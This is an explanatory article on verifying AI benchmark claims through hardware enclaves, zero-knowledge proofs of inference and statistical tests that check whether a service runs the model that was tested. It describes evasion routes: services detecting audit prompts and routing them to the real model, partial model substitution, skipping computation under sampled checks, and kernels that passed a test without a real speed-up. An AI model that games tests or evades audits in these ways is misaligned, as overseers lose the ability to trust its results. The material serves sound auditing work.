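The team's prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a graphics processor. It ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and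 colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on graphics processors that support enclaves.

The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The signed result is therefore for a weaker model than the one a company would sell. Outsiders can at least see this in the record, because the two versions have different hashes.

Everybody still has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the test on several makers' hardware, so that a forger would have to defeat the security of every machine, but then a leak from any one machine would expose the model or the questions. The public also has to trust whoever approved the secret questions, in this design a regulator.

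Current enclaves are unsuitable for models whose weights take up several terabytes, and they offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers. OpenMined, which develops confidential audits of this kind, presented its approach at the meeting.

### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In a benchmark, a developer can keep the model's weights secret while proving that the weights matching a published hash produce a given answer to a given question. Outsiders then have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, rather than a chip maker.

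South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that can prove a test result without handing over the model, and it works for many kinds of model. It converts the model into equations that cover every step of its calculation. The company runs the test in the normal way, and the system then proves for each answer that all the equations hold. The company can publish these proofs with the answers or combine them into one proof that reveals only the score.

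Checking a proof is much faster than repeating the calculation because the system encodes the numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. If the checker tests one point picked at random from N possible ones, then

chance that a false claim passes ≤ d / N

With a polynomial of degree one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, the chance that a false claim passes the check is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴. In practice, the point comes from a hash of the company's earlier commitments, so the company can't choose a point that favors it and no checker has to be online.

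Producing the proof takes the most computing. South and colleagues tested a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and each proof took 46 minutes and covered a single token. At that rate, proving an answer of 100 tokens would take about 77 hours of computing. The company could, however, publish the answer immediately, produce the proofs in parallel and release them later.

Proofs have become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it checks only a path through the network and reveals the weights along it. Two far more capable systems came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company developed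 with outside researchers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system for models whose weights are already public.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
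| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

The hardware differed, so only the large differences in speed are informative. FlashProve's figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). It also reports that a one-time commitment to Maverick's weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A proof takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary use of the model.

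That is a small burden for a short benchmark, though a heavy one for a chatbot. Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so proving the answers to all 1,205 problems in GSM1k, the rewritten school arithmetic test, would cost about $77 and take 31 hours on one graphics processor. The proofs can't yet cover the long reasoning behind the results that attract the most attention. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384, while Epoch AI allows a million tokens for a single FrontierMath problem.

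### What these proofs leave open

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model from the tester, but the company needs to see the questions to produce the proof. Only the enclave hides both the model from the tester and the questions from the company.

The proof also covers a slightly different calculation from the one customers get. Language models normally run on rounded decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5, Sable's version picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, which is close enough for many purposes. But a company would have to either sell the whole-number version or accept that its proof applies to a near copy of its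 product.

Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default FlashProve checks only one token of a reply, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability at that point. It also can't detect when somebody has cut a reply short. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the software in use match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

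Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the whole-number copy by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the system checks k samples, it catches the problem with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

By default, the system takes 105 samples in each of three groups and guarantees to catch a company only if at least half the calculation is wrong. The probability of missing that much is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ for each group, which leaves a wide margin even if the company retries 2⁶⁴ times. However, a company could skip just under half the calculation every time with no guarantee of being caught. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples per group and makes each proof about 6.6 times as much work. A proof already takes 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

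### Testing whether a service runs the model that was tested

Statistical tests need nothing from the company except ordinary access. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the public service, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. One common measure of the difference, which *AgentProv* (2026) uses, is

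MMD² = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

where A and B are the two samples and each term is an average over pairs of answers. If both samples come from one model, the result should be close to zero. The tester can mix the answers and divide them at random many times to see how large a difference chance produces.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied such tests to unofficial resellers of well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave measurably different answers from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a service that passes may still be running the wrong model, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried.

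An honest service can also fail a check that compares text, because a different system prompt or a setting that makes answers more random changes the text without changing the model. *AgentProv* therefore compares which software tools a model selects, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its experiments.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest service could pass a test by recognising unusual test prompts and sending those to the real model. The service could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it did so 10% of the time, a tester who sent 200 requests would get about 20 answers from the cheaper model and 180 from the real one. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be surprising from the advertised model at any randomness setting. Its experiments used almost 144,000 responses, many of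 them from honest services, to measure false alarms as well as detections.

To check a milestone claim this way, outsiders need a reliable sample from the model that earned the score. An evaluator with access before release could save a few thousand of its answers and publish them later for anyone to compare with the released product's answers. For o3, this comparison could have shown that the released model differed from the December preview before OpenAI confirmed it. It would not have shown which model was better at mathematics.

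### Errors that a valid proof can't catch

South and colleagues write that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A valid proof of the 80.3% score on SWE-bench Pro would not have fixed the roughly 30% of tasks that were broken. Sakana's fastest kernels did pass their test, so a proof would have confirmed a speed-up that didn't exist.

Both of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores could have valid proofs, because each was correct for its harness. An enclave's record includes a hash of the test code, which would show that the two runs used different software, but readers would still have to decide which run was relevant to their question.

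A proof also can't check how a company describes its score. It could confirm every multiple-choice answer that GPT-4 gave on the bar exam, but the model's rank among human candidates would still depend on whether it was compared with February or July test takers.
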